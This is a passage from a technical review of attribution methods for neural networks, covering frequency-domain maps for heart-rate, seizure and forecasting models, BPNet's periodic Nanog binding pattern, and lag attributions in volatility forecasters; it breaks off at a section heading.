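Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), in *CENDRe*, interpret such a product of gradient and input as the output's response to a small percentage increase in the power at one frequency. Amplifying a wave is often a more realistic change than changing a single reading. They use this measure to locate recurring patterns inside convolutional networks. In networks trained on recordings of faulty bearings, the frequency bands they found included those engineers inspect for each fault.

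However, when the input is a pure wave, the position of the peak in a frequency map comes from the input, and only its height depends on the model. For example, a model that only returns the last value of the series reads a single time step and does not measure frequency. But if its input is a 4 Hz wave that ends on a crest, the frequency map assigns the whole output to 4 Hz, as it does for the hand-built network. Shifting the wave by a quarter of a cycle distinguishes the two models, because it changes this model's output from a to 0 and leaves the hand-built network's output unchanged.

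### Tests on heart rate, seizures and forecasts

The ICML 2026 version of the paper includes deletion and insertion tests. One of them uses a network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor worn on the wrist. In one recording, its estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, and the frequency map highlighted the heart rate and twice that rate. In another, the error was 26.78 beats per minute, and the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. A user could tell from such a map that an estimate is based on interference, such as arm movement.

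The table shows the change in estimated heart rate, in beats per minute, after removing the highest-scoring inputs or keeping only those, averaged over 15 people. The random rows show the change after removing or keeping randomly chosen frequencies.

| Share of inputs removed or kept | 3.125% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed: highest-scoring frequencies (larger is better) | 66.39 | 133.56 | 127.13 |
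| Removed: highest-scoring time points | 10.13 | 50.86 | 104.84 |
| Removed: random frequencies | 8.53 | 37.03 | 68.34 |
| Kept: highest-scoring frequencies (smaller is better) | 37.98 | 20.08 | 9.86 |
| Kept: highest-scoring time points | 94.58 | 57.27 | 58.61 |
| Kept: random frequencies | 123.71 | 100.39 | 66.67 |

The frequency scores clearly identify influential frequencies better than chance. The comparison with time points is less fair, because one frequency holds all the energy in a pure wave, while the highest 3 percent of time points hold only about 6 percent. Removing the frequency therefore does more damage, whatever the quality of the scores. A ranking by the size of the inputs alone might also do well, as in Kechyn's tests, but Kechris and colleagues do not report one. The average change of 134 beats per minute is larger than a normal resting heart rate, which suggests that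 some altered inputs no longer resembled real recordings.

For seizure detection, they used a transformer that takes electrical signals from the scalp as input. Independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into statistically independent sources, gave 19 components. In their main example, a component containing the spikes and waves of a seizure at about 4.5 Hz received most of the score, and components containing muscle activity received almost none. They then tested the first window that the model classified as a seizure in each subject. Removing the highest-scoring component changed the seizure probability by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.01 for a random component. Keeping only the highest-scoring component changed it by 0.07, compared with 0.44 for keeping only a random one. This is good evidence that the highest-scoring component was the one the model relied on, although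 each subject contributed only one window.

The third test uses TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on other series. Kechris and colleagues gave it 512 steps of an artificial series with an exponential trend and a seasonal cycle, and measured how much each part contributed to the forecast. One step ahead, the forecast was off by 0.2. The trend contributed 7.5 units and the season −1.96, which agreed with the true values. Further ahead, the error grew to 2.14, with the trend's contribution off by 21 percent and the season's by 5.1 percent. The researchers therefore attribute most of the error to the trend.

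The agreement one step ahead is weak evidence that the model separates trend from season. A forecaster that only repeats the latest value would credit each part with that part's latest value, which is almost right one step later. Rezaei and Liu (2024) identify the underlying problem in *Explanation Space*: when the parts add up to the series, they all receive the same gradient at any given time step, so their scores can differ only if their values do. To correct for this, they remove each part in turn and weight its scores by how much the model's confidence falls.

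### The analyst's choice of domain

An obvious objection to the method is that the analyst chooses the domain. An analyst who expects a model to use frequencies can always draw a map in frequencies, and for a rhythmic series that map will usually look clear. Kechris and colleagues reply that the analyst should choose the domain based on knowledge of the signal. A heartbeat has a rate, so frequency is the natural way to describe it, and seizures and muscle activity come from different sources. They acknowledge that an unsuitable domain can mislead and that the scores alone cannot prove how a model behaves. They also suggest combining several transforms and leave automatic selection to future work.

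This reply is convincing for heart rate, where we know in advance from physiology which frequencies should matter. It helps less with a model that forecasts prices or sales, where people consult the map because they don't know what matters.

Other frequency methods leave the same choice to the analyst. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) adds an inverse Fourier transform in front of a trained model and passes the existing scores back through it. In a classifier that predicts a speaker's sex from a voice recording, the scores for time steps were spread over the loud parts, while the frequency scores were concentrated between 180 and 200 Hz, a range typical of female voices, and at multiples of that range. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2025) hides parts of the spectrum and observes the output.

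Kechris and colleagues prove that their Fourier scores are equivalent to Integrated Gradients passed through such an added layer. Yet in their comparison on recordings of spoken digits, the Fourier method has a faithfulness score of 0.19 and the added-layer version 0.252 (lower is better). They took the second figure from Brüsch and colleagues, so the gap presumably reflects differences in the experiments. That gap is larger than the one between the Fourier method and FreqRISE, which scored 0.160, so these figures cannot be used to tell which method is better.

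Rezaei and Liu suggest choosing the domain automatically, for example the one in which the map has the fewest large scores. But a map computed by multiplying by the input can be sparse just because the input is sparse in that domain, as with the pure wave. In *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025), Rezaei, Halev and Liu also found that the sparsest map can omit half of what a model uses. They trained classifiers on artificial series that contained a short distinctive shape, a dominant frequency or both. When both were present, the time map could highlight the shape while the frequency map highlighted the dominant frequency.

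They therefore recommend showing both the time map and the frequency map whenever the two cannot describe the same feature, which they detect using the uncertainty principle. If a series of N steps is non-zero at A time steps and its Fourier transform is non-zero at B frequencies, then A × B is at least N. They argue that when both maps are too concentrated to satisfy a version of this rule, the maps must highlight different features.

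The model that returns the last value is a counterexample. It uses only one feature, but for a 4 Hz wave ending on a crest, its time map and its frequency map each have one non-zero score, which breaks the rule for any series of more than one value. The rule applies to a series and its own transform, and a frequency map is not the transform of a time map. In two of the networks tested by Rezaei and colleagues, maps from LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the input, broke the rule in 78 to 100 percent of the samples with only one kind of feature. Maps from Integrated Gradients broke it in at most 40 percent of the samples with both features in those networks, so the rule usually missed the cases it was meant to find.

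## A DNA-binding model with a repeat of about ten and a half bases: a periodic pattern checked against biology

The hand-built network had a periodic map with a known cause, but its weights did not come from training. Models of DNA are trained, and laboratory experiments can check some of their maps. DNA is a chain of four kinds of base, written A, C, G and T, and a network can slide kernels along it as it does along a time series. Because the chain has no past or future, the kernels cover bases on both sides of each position. Biologists can measure where a protein attaches to the chain, change a few chosen bases in living cells and measure again. The same check is impossible for recorded electricity demand, because nobody can repeat a past day with a different temperature.

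*Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) introduced BPNet, a convolutional network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. Its attribution maps for the protein Nanog show a pattern that repeats about every 10.5 bases, close to one full turn of the DNA double helix. The route counts, frequency calculations and small numerical examples below were made for this reference.

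### What BPNet predicts

Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and control the activity of genes. Each favours a short pattern of bases, called a motif. Avsec and colleagues used ChIP-nexus to measure the binding of four of them (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) in mouse embryonic stem cells. In this method, an enzyme trims the DNA back to the bound protein, which marks the protein's position at single-base resolution. They found significant binding in 147,974 regions, each 1,000 bases long.

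For each protein, BPNet predicts the total binding in a region and how it is distributed over positions. On chromosomes that Avsec and colleagues kept out of training, the predicted positions of strong binding matched the measured ones about as well as a repeat of the experiment did.

The network's first layer has 64 kernels of width 25. Nine layers with kernels of width 3 follow, each with a skip connection and twice the dilation of the layer before. The network has no pooling. The stated receptive field reaches 1,034 bases to either side, which fits dilations from 2 to 512, since 12 + (2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1,034. All four proteins share these ten layers, and each has its own output layers.

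Avsec and colleagues made the maps using DeepLIFT with an all-zero baseline. As with Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the change in the output. BPNet has an output at every position, so they summed the scores across all output positions, giving more weight to positions with more predicted binding.

### The ripple around Nanog motifs

Avsec and colleagues averaged the scores around the Nanog motifs, subtracted a smoothed copy and took the Fourier transform of the remainder. The period was 10.5 ± 0.3 bases. Other experiments have measured one turn of the DNA helix at 10 to 11 bases.

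Much of the ripple came from As and Ts at regular intervals beside the motif. These bases were not unusually common at those positions, but where they occurred, they contributed strongly to the predicted binding. The ripple is therefore unlikely to come from a periodic pattern in the input itself, unlike the weekly cycle in the 28-day forecast's map.

Motifs a whole number of turns apart lie on the same side of the helix, where proteins bound to them could touch. Avsec and colleagues suggest this contact as one explanation for the periodic pattern. Another is that Nanog binds DNA wound around nucleosomes, the protein spools that package it, where only the outward side is free. The map does not show which explanation is correct.

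### Could dilations of 2, 4, 8 and so on produce it?

Suppose BPNet had one channel and equal weights. Each dilated layer would then have one path to each side and two straight ahead, one through the middle weight and one through the skip connection. Over the nine layers, the number of paths is 512 in the middle, 511 two bases away, 510 four bases away and so on, down to 1 at a distance of 1,022. The count falls linearly with no ripple, except that odd distances have no paths. The first layer, which spans 25 bases, nearly closes these gaps, because any 25 neighbouring bases include 12 or 13 at even distances.

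Skip connections matter less when there are many channels, because a skip stays in its own channel while a kernel reads all 64. Without skips, the counts contain waves of 32, 16, 8 and 32/3 = 10.7 bases, the last of which is within the measured range. But after the first layer, the 8-base wave is 4 times as strong as the 10.7-base wave, and the 16-base wave is 16 times as strong. With equal weights, the architecture would therefore produce these two waves more readily than the observed one. Trained weights are not equal, so this calculation makes an architectural cause unlikely but does not exclude it.

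The comparison between proteins is better evidence. In the maps for Nanog binding, the ripple appeared around several kinds of motif, including those of Sox2 and another protein, Zic3. The same motifs had no ripple in the maps for the other three proteins. All four maps come from the same shared layers and the same attribution method, DeepLIFT, so the layout and the method cannot be the whole cause. Something in the Nanog data must have contributed to the difference.

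Avsec and colleagues also varied the number of layers. With only one convolutional layer, the distances between the Nanog motifs that the model identified no longer showed the repeat. The repeat may have disappeared because the dilated layers create it, or because a single layer of width 25 cannot relate a motif to another one 40 bases away and so could not have learned it.

Five networks trained on different subsets of the data gave the same preferred distances, so the repeat is not an accident of one training run. It could still be an effect of the architecture, which all five networks shared.

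### Moving a motif inside the model

To test the effect of distance without an attribution map, Avsec and colleagues placed one motif, A, in the middle of 128 random sequences and a second motif, B, up to 160 bases away. They then read off the predicted binding at A. Some of the binding predicted there may spill over from B, so they subtracted the amount that B produces at that position on its own:

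effect of B on A = (h(AB) − (h(B) − h(0))) / h(A)

Here h is the height of the predicted binding at A's position when the sequence contains both motifs, only B, neither or only A. For example, if these heights are 18, 3, 1 and 10, in that order, the effect is (18 − (3 − 1))/10 = 1.6, so B raises the predicted binding at A by 60 percent.

A second Nanog motif strongly increased predicted Nanog binding, by an amount that rose and fell periodically with the distance between the two motifs. A Sox2 motif had a similar periodic effect on predicted Nanog binding, strongest at distances below 35 bases, but a Nanog motif did not increase predicted Sox2 binding.

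This shows that the network's output depends on the spacing, so the ripple is not an artefact of the method. It does not show that Nanog behaves this way in a cell. Random sequences with ideal motifs are also unlike natural DNA. When Avsec and colleagues instead started from real sequences and replaced one motif of a pair with random bases, the effects were smaller but changed with distance in much the same way. Later work uses similar tests. *ChromBPNet* (2025), which predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins, found that at a specific spacing and orientation, the motifs for FOS and TEAD together raise accessibility by more than the sum of their separate effects.

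### Measured binding

The repeat also appears in the ChIP-nexus measurements. Nanog binding at pairs of motifs rose and fell with the distance between the motifs. The curve for pairs of Nanog motifs is based on 8,930 data points. The network could therefore have learned the repeat from its training data.

This check is partly circular, because BPNet's own scores helped decide which sequences counted as motifs. The problem is worse for the finding that distances between motifs cluster at multiples of about 10.5 bases. If the network scores a motif more highly when another lies at a preferred distance, it will also find more motifs at those distances.

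In *MEPP*, Delos Santos, Duttke and colleagues (2022) avoided this by using no trained network. They searched the mouse genome for Nanog motifs by sequence alone and took more than 3 million stretches of DNA around them. At each position, they correlated the presence of a Sox2 motif with Nanog binding in a different dataset. The correlation rose and fell about every 10 bases. This independently supports the effect of Sox2 motifs on Nanog. It does not test pairs of Nanog motifs, because the researchers removed overlapping stretches to keep repeated Nanog motifs from causing the pattern.

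Avsec and colleagues also trained BPNet on data from ChIP-seq, an older, less precise method that doesn't use the trimming enzyme. The preferred distances between Nanog motifs appeared again, so the enzyme probably didn't cause the repeat.

### Edits in living cells

In a laboratory test, Avsec and colleagues used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to break a Sox2 motif and, in separate cells, a Nanog motif 122 bases away in the same region of the mouse genome. They measured binding in three independently derived cell lines for each edit.

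Breaking the Sox2 motif stopped Sox2 from binding there and nearly eliminated Nanog binding close by. It also reduced binding at the intact Nanog motif. Breaking the Nanog motif left Sox2 binding unchanged but reduced the periodic Nanog binding around the broken motif. BPNet had predicted all these changes.

The edits confirm that Nanog depends on Sox2 more than the reverse, and that a Nanog motif supports further Nanog binding around it, but they do not confirm the period because both motifs stayed where they were. A direct test would insert five bases between two motifs, turning one to the opposite side of the helix, and then insert ten or eleven instead, returning it to the original side. If the repeat is real, binding should fall with the first insertion and largely recover with the second.

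*Defining the DNA Binding Specificity of GRHL2* (2026) describes such an experiment on another protein, using artificial DNA outside the cell. The probes contained two copies of the GRHL2 motif with an increasing number of bases between them. When both copies pointed the same way, binding varied with a period of about 5.5 bases, roughly half a turn of the helix. This is evidence, obtained without a neural network, that spacing can affect binding periodically. However, the period differs from Nanog's, so the result cannot replace the missing Nanog test.

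In *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs*, Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2025) studied the same cells. They trained BPNet on binding and ChromBPNet on accessibility, using the same 154,827 regions. Both models learned the motifs of Sox2, Klf4 and Zic3, but only the binding model learned the Nanog motif. This agrees with other experiments, in which removing Nanog had little effect on accessibility. Whether a motif appears in these maps therefore depends on what the network was trained to predict as well as on the input DNA.

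Weilert and colleagues used new CRISPR edits to break two identical Sox2 motifs in one region. Breaking the one close to other motifs reduced accessibility more than threefold, while breaking the more distant one reduced it only slightly. The models had predicted which edit would have the larger effect, though not the exact sizes. These edits also broke motifs without moving them. Weilert and colleagues warn that changing several motifs at once in the model's input can produce sequences unlike its training data, which makes the predictions less reliable.

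Few attribution maps of DNA models have been checked this much. *Position* (2026), a conference paper on interpreting genomic models, calls on the field to go beyond anecdotal evaluation and notes that understanding of these models lags behind their predictive success. Evidence for the Nanog repeat comes from many genomic regions, but the 2021 laboratory test of BPNet's predictions covered only one.

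### Penalising rapid variation during training

Many other maps from DNA models are noisy and change between training runs. Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, added a penalty for noisy maps to the training objective. This penalty changes what the model learns, which filtering a finished map does not do.

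At each training step, they compute a gradient-based map, smooth it slightly and take its Fourier transform. They then minimise

prediction error + λ · P, where P = 1 − Σ wᵢ · mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the share of the map's total wave strength at frequency i, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The factor wᵢ is 1 up to a limit T and 1/(1 + (i − T)^0.2) above it. Frequencies up to T therefore add nothing to the penalty. A frequency just above T adds half its share, and one 100 places higher adds about 72 percent of its share. Tseng and colleagues chose T by assuming that no motif is shorter than 6 or 7 bases.

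They trained networks on four datasets, with and without the penalty. Some networks predicted only whether a protein binds (binary), and others predicted the whole binding profile. The table shows the results for Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2. The similarity score compares two maps of the same sequence, and the last row uses binding sites from separate ChIP-nexus measurements. Higher values are better throughout the table.

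| Without → with the penalty | Binary network | Profile network |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between training runs | 107.0 → 129.0 | 216.7 → 246.5 |
| Similarity between training on all data and on 1 percent | 43.1 → 53.1 | 66.9 → 109.7 |
| Share of importance at measured binding sites | 0.806 → 0.830 | 0.689 → 0.787 |

As with SmoothGrad, greater similarity alone would be weak evidence. The last row is more convincing because it compares the maps with independent measurements. A test on artificial sequences with planted motifs is also more convincing, since the share of importance on the motifs rose from 0.218 to 0.659. With the penalty, the binary network's accuracy for the three proteins also rose, from 84.6 to 85.4 percent.

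### Would the penalty erase a real repeat?

In a sequence of 1,000 bases, wave number i has a period of 1,000/i bases. The Nanog repeat is near number 95, and a limit of 6 to 7 bases corresponds to numbers 143 to 167, so the penalty should not suppress the repeat. Narrow peaks every 10.5 bases also contain a wave of 5.25 bases, which is shorter than the limit, so the penalty may round the peaks. Tseng and colleagues trained on Nanog data but do not discuss the Nanog repeat in the main text.

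A ripple with GRHL2's period of 5.5 bases would be above the limit. But a periodic effect of distance need not produce a ripple in the map of each sequence. A correct map of one GRHL2 probe might show only two blocks of eight bases, with the repeat visible only by comparing scores across probes with different spacing. The penalty would affect a network that produces such blocks much less than one that responds to single bases 5.5 positions apart.

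One of the paper's experiments shows that the penalty can suppress a useful signal. Tseng and colleagues simulated DNA in which the sequences that bind the protein had up to 4 percentage points more G and C in the background. Networks trained without the penalty learned to use this difference, and relied on it more as it grew. Networks trained with the penalty largely ignored it. A network that counts G and C gives those bases the opposite score to A and T, so its attribution map varies rapidly along the sequence. Tseng and colleagues count the suppression as a benefit because they want to find motifs. But the background did help predict binding in these data, so the penalty suppressed a correct dependence on the input.

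The assumption that motifs are wide may be wrong for time series. A single spike contains all frequencies equally. Without the initial smoothing, a spike in a map of 1,000 steps would have a penalty of about 0.5, while a smooth bump much wider than the limit would have almost none. If a demand forecaster correctly relied on the value exactly 24 hours back, the penalty would push it to spread that reliance over the neighbouring hours. Its map would look cleaner and describe the new model correctly, but the broad peak would be a result of the penalty rather than the data.

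### Noise from the coding of the bases

Another source of noise is the way DNA is encoded. One-hot coding gives each position four inputs, one for each base, and sets the input for the base that is present to 1 and the others to 0. The four inputs always add up to 1, so the training data contain no examples in which all four rise together. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, point out that the network can respond arbitrarily to such a change without making worse predictions, but the gradient still includes that response.

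Their correction subtracts the mean of the four derivatives at each position. Suppose the derivatives for A, C, G and T are 5, 3, 3 and 1. Their mean is 3, so the corrected values are 2, 0, 0 and −2. If the base present is A, its score falls from 5 to 2. The estimated effect of replacing A with C stays the same, since 3 − 5 and 0 − 2 both give −2.

Majdandzic and colleagues measured the problem by the angle between the gradient and the directions in which the four inputs still add up to 1. In the example, this angle is about 65 degrees. In their networks, it exceeded 60 degrees at 5 to 15 percent of positions and 30 degrees at 20 to 40 percent. They trained each of four networks 50 times, from different random starting weights, on artificial sequences with planted motifs. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the planted motifs, for plain gradients and for methods such as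 Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

Real binding data have no planted answer, so the researchers used the average map of 50 networks as a substitute. These networks differed only in their starting weights and number of first-layer kernels. Averaging reduces random noise but keeps any pattern that the networks' shared layout imposes, so the average map is a poor standard for judging ripples.

The correction cannot erase a real repeat in the effects of changing one base into another, whatever its period, because it leaves the differences between the four derivatives unchanged. It can remove a ripple that raises and lowers all four derivatives together, which is safe because such a ripple does not alter those differences. Majdandzic and colleagues stress that other noise remains. Tests that replace bases with other bases, such as the motif insertions in BPNet, do not need the correction.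 BPNet's DeepLIFT maps are less protected from the noise it removes, because their all-zero baseline is not a possible DNA sequence. Avsec and colleagues chose that baseline because its scores agreed best with the effects of actual base changes in the model.

Most time series consist of measurements that can change independently, so their gradients do not have this problem. It can occur with categories, such as the day of the week when it is coded as seven inputs of which exactly one is 1. The input for Saturday cannot rise unless another day's input falls. Subtracting the mean of the seven derivatives from each one would remove the part of the gradient that corresponds to changing the inputs' sum, which is always 1.

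## A volatility forecaster whose important lags changed with the analysis and the training run

Five BPNet networks trained on different subsets of the data produced similar distances between Nanog motifs, but networks that forecast share-price volatility are less consistent about which past days matter. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Iannone and colleagues (2026) trained many networks on the same financial data and found that networks with nearly equal errors can compute different functions. The paper's March version and October revision also differ on which lags matter to the convolutional network. The route counts, pooling calculations, worked examples and suggested link to quarterly earnings below come from this report.

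### The task and the networks

Volatility is the typical size of a share's price movements. The networks forecast the next day's volatility from daily volatility over the last 100 trading days. Cortesi and colleagues estimated each day's volatility from the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The 3,155,303 daily records run from January 2000 to December 2024. The test set is 564,795 observations from the end of this period.

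Besides the convolutional network, they trained a fully connected network, a transformer and an LSTM, which processes the days in order and carries a memory forward. They trained each of the four architectures with three optimizers, which use gradients of the training error to correct the weights. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) corrects each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam rescales the correction to each weight according to the size of that weight's recent gradients, and Muon evens out the correction across the directions in which a layer's weight matrix can change. They trained each of the 12 combinations 13 times, varying the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

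The convolutional network has three convolutional layers with kernels of width 8, one zero of padding at each end, and 64, 128 and 256 channels. Average pooling then reduces each channel to 16 values. Two fully connected layers, with 512 and 256 units, combine these values, and the network outputs a single forecast.

The models had similar errors. A linear regression on the 100 lags had a squared error of 0.5751, on a scale where always forecasting the mean scores about 1. An average of three networks, including the convolutional network trained with Adam, had an error of 0.5730, lower than that of each network alone. In the revision, the typical errors of the compared models differ by less than 0.7 percent, while their predictions differ by 5 to 17 percent of the typical error.

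The gain from averaging is evidence that the three networks learned different functions, as Cortesi and colleagues say. But averaging several runs of a single configuration would probably help too, so the gain doesn't show that the optimizer caused the differences. The differences are also modest on real data. If two equally accurate models have predictions that differ by 17 percent of the typical error, their errors still have a correlation of about 0.986.

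### Two accounts of the important lags

The March version used SHAP values from one run of each configuration, the run with the median validation loss (the error on data set aside for choosing settings). It reported that, for all three optimizers, the convolutional networks had high SHAP scores on the latest days and on the same distant inputs, 36 to 38. It concluded that the pattern of lags depended more on the architecture than on the optimizer.

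The October revision changed the attribution protocol and reports medians over all 13 runs. In this version, recent lags dominate, and the smaller peaks further back differ by optimizer. The March version also supports the importance of recent days, but its distant peaks were the same for every optimizer.

The revised protocol is better because a run with a median loss is typical in its accuracy, but its map may not be typical when all runs are almost equally accurate. However, taking the median separately at each lag can hide a peak whose position varies between runs. Suppose every run has one distant peak, at lag 62 in four runs, lag 63 in four and lag 64 in five. At each of these lags most runs have no peak, so the median map shows none.

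The portfolio results also changed between versions. Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to sort shares into five groups every day and measured turnover, the fraction of a portfolio that has to be traded. In the March version, the convolutional network's turnover for the most volatile group was 0.059 with SGD, 0.143 with Muon and 0.157 with Adam. The revision corrects the SGD figure to 0.138 and leaves the other two unchanged, which removes most of the apparent effect of the optimizer on this network's turnover.

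### The latest days have few routes through the network

The paper gives no stride for the convolutions. This calculation assumes a stride of 1 and pooling only after the last convolution. A stride of 2 in every layer would leave 9 positions, fewer than the 16 values the pooling produces, so a stride of 1 seems more plausible.

Each layer then shortens the series by five positions, from 100 to 95, 90 and 85, because a kernel of width 8 removes seven and the padding restores two. The latest day enters only the last two windows of the first layer, and their outputs enter only a few windows of the next, so the day has 14 routes to the last convolutional layer. A day in the middle can pass through 8 windows at each of the three layers, which gives it 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 routes.

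The second row of the table counts only routes that end in the last of the 16 pooled values, which is the average of the final six positions.

| Days before the forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes to the last convolutional layer | 14 | 28 | 48 | 110 | 390 | 492 | 512 | 512 |
| Routes to the last pooled value | 14 | 28 | 48 | 106 | 270 | 188 | 56 | 0 |

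With independent random weights, the derivative for a middle day would typically be about six times as large as for the latest day, so an untrained network's map should fade towards the present. A map dominated by the latest days is therefore good evidence that training created the dependence on those days.

The fully connected layers can favour recent days by giving the last pooled value a large weight. But with equal kernel weights, the forecast would still be most sensitive to the day 11 days before it, which has 270 routes through the network, compared with 14 for yesterday. To make yesterday the most important day, training also has to strengthen the few kernel weights through which yesterday's value reaches the end of the network.

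This argument compares the map with the layout, so it doesn't depend on how many runs agree. It applies only to the last 18 days and, by symmetry, the first 18. From 19 to 82 days before the forecast, every day has 512 routes, so the route count gives no day in that range an advantage over another.

### Pooling windows that overlap

The layout could also produce regular peaks because its 85 positions do not divide evenly into 16 pooling windows. *Update start_index and end_index for adaptive pooling (#84010)*, a code change to the software library PyTorch, gives the rule for placing the windows. For n positions and m windows, window b (counting from 0) starts at b·n/m rounded down and ends just before (b + 1)·n/m rounded up. Neighbouring windows therefore overlap wherever the boundary between them is not a whole number. *Questions about Adaptive Average Pooling 2D*, a discussion on PyTorch's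 forum, gives an example with five positions and three windows. The windows cover positions 1–2, 2–4 and 4–5, so positions 2 and 4 each count twice.

With 85 positions and 16 windows, 12 windows cover 6 positions and 4 cover 7. Each window shares one position with the next, and the shared positions lie 5 or 6 steps apart. If the following layer gives all windows equal weight, a shared position has a weight of 0.31 or 0.33 and the others have 0.14 or 0.17. The gradient at this point in the network then has a ripple, with peaks at the shared positions about twice as high as the values between them.

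With equal kernel weights, each convolution averages the gradient over eight neighbouring positions on the way back to the input, and three convolutions reduce the ripple to only 2.4 percent above and below the mean. The remaining ripple repeats every 16 days, like the pattern of six- and seven-step windows. Overlap could therefore produce clear peaks every 5 or 6 days only if the trained kernels preserve the ripple, for example by responding mainly to a single day.

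Cortesi and colleagues do not test this. Retraining with a 95-day input would leave 80 positions, which divide into 16 pooling windows of exactly five. This would remove the overlap, much as a slightly larger picture size evened out the padding for Alsallakh and colleagues. But the fully connected layer would still have a separate weight for each pooling window, so the map could change level about every five days if neighbouring weights were very different.

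### A peak one quarter back

The distant inputs in the March version form a single cluster. Overlap would produce a row of peaks, so they do not look like an effect of it. The paper numbers the inputs from 0, the value 100 days before the forecast, to 99, the latest day, so inputs 36 to 38 lie 62 to 64 trading days back.

Large US companies report earnings every quarter, or about every 63 trading days, and their share prices often move sharply when they do. A network could have learned that high volatility 63 days ago suggests another earnings report tomorrow. The layout gives these inputs no more routes than their neighbours, so learned dependence is the more likely explanation.

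That does not show that the earnings cycle is the cause. Companies do not report exactly 63 trading days apart, so the useful information may be spread over a week or more of lags. Different runs could then have peaks at different lags in that range and still forecast almost equally well. Both versions of the paper would therefore be compatible with a quarterly effect in the data, even though the exact lag varies between runs.

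### How much depends on the optimizer

To separate the effect of the optimizer from ordinary variation between runs, Cortesi and colleagues compare the distance between networks trained with different optimizers with the distance between repeated runs of the same one. For the convolutional network trained with Adam and Muon, the first distance is 1.38 times the second. The square of this ratio is 1.9, so if the distance is a root-mean-square difference, ordinary variation would account for a little over half of the squared difference between an Adam network and a Muon network.

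In a further test, the optimizers started from identical weights and processed the examples in identical order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, models trained with different optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as models from repeated runs of either optimizer alone. The ratio should be close to 1 if the optimizers only took different random paths to the same collection of functions. This is strong evidence that the optimizer affects which function a network learns, although for the convolutional network with Adam and Muon the effect is not much larger than the variation between runs.

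In a related experiment in the March version, Cortesi and colleagues took a model already trained with Adam and continued training it with SGD. The model's response to changes in the input became simpler, until it matched the response of one trained with SGD from the start. Switching from SGD to Adam brought back the more complex response. Using Adam for only the first 500 steps made no visible difference to the final SGD model.

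Each switch of optimizer also changed the learning rate (the size of the corrections) and the weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero), so the experiment compares whole training recipes. This matters little to a reader of attribution maps, since any part of the recipe can change the map without changing the error, but it does matter to someone who wants to know which setting to keep fixed.

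Cortesi and colleagues offer a possible mechanism for the difference between the functions learned with Adam and SGD, but do not claim that it is the cause. Near the final weights of the convolutional network, the training error curved about five times as sharply with Adam as with SGD (239.9 against 51.5 in the direction of greatest curvature). Large weight updates are unstable where the error curves sharply, which can push SGD towards flatter regions. This curvature describes how the error responds to changes in the weights, so it does not predict which lags will have high scores.

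Having only 13 runs also limits what one can conclude about small peaks. If the scores at a lag roughly follow a normal distribution, the median of 13 runs has a standard error of about 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference between two such medians has a standard error of about 0.49. Among 100 lags, about five would differ by more than two standard errors even if two optimizers produced the same distribution of maps. A difference between optimizers is therefore weak evidence at one isolated lag, but harder to attribute to chance when it extends over many lags.

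### What correlated lags do to SHAP values

Volatility changes slowly, so neighbouring days carry similar information, and the revised paper cautions that this affects the SHAP values. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows the effect in a linear model, where each SHAP value depends only on its own input's deviation from the mean if the inputs are independent, but also on the values of other inputs if they are correlated.

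For example, suppose the forecast is yesterday's value, and the values for yesterday and the day before each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. If the software fills in unknown days independently, the day before yesterday scores zero, which matches what the model does. If the software instead fills in an unknown day with its expected value given the known day, revealing the day before yesterday changes the expected forecast by 0.6 times that day's value when it is revealed first, and by nothing when it is revealed second. Its score is the average of these two changes, 0.3 times its value, although the model doesn't use that day.

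Filling in days independently avoids this but feeds the model unrealistic series. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* constructs a case where this matters. The series has two values, a and b, and in the data b is always δ times a. The paper compares the models

f(a, b) = βb

g(a, b) = βb + γ(b − δa)

The term in brackets is zero for every series in the data, so both models always give the same forecast. Yet KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values, gave an average score of 0.00 to a in f and 0.20 in g. Gradient maps gave it 0.00 and 0.25.

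The paper counts the scores for g as errors, on the principle that models that agree on all realistic inputs should have the same attribution. That principle is reasonable for studying how a model behaves on real data. But if a recording fault changes a but not b, g's forecast changes and f's does not, and the scores correctly describe this difference. Two volatility networks with nearly identical forecasts can have different SHAP values for the same reason.

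Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, propose a measure that uses more realistic inputs. They predict one lag from all the others by linear regression, replace its value with that prediction and measure how much the forecast changes. In a linear model, the average squared change is the lag's squared weight times the part of the lag's variance that the regression leaves unexplained.

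One test used 1,000 steps of a simulated series in which each value depended on lags 1 and 3, with weights 0.4 and −0.5, but not directly on lag 2. The measure scored lags 1 and 3 highest for both a fitted linear model and an LSTM. This shows that attribution can recover the right lags despite correlation when the true weights are large, but detecting small differences between lags 62, 63 and 64 is harder.

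The replacement method also fails when one lag fully determines another. In the example with *a* and *b*, it assigns zero to *a* in both models, as the paper on marginal methods requires. But it also assigns zero to *b*, because *a* predicts *b* perfectly, so neither input appears to matter although the forecast changes from day to day. *TempShap* (2026) adapts SHAP values to inputs that can substitute for one another and reports better rankings in deletion tests that replace values with the mean. These tests measure how the forecast responds to a changed input, so they do not settle how to divide credit between inputs that normally change together.

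### Linear models as a reference

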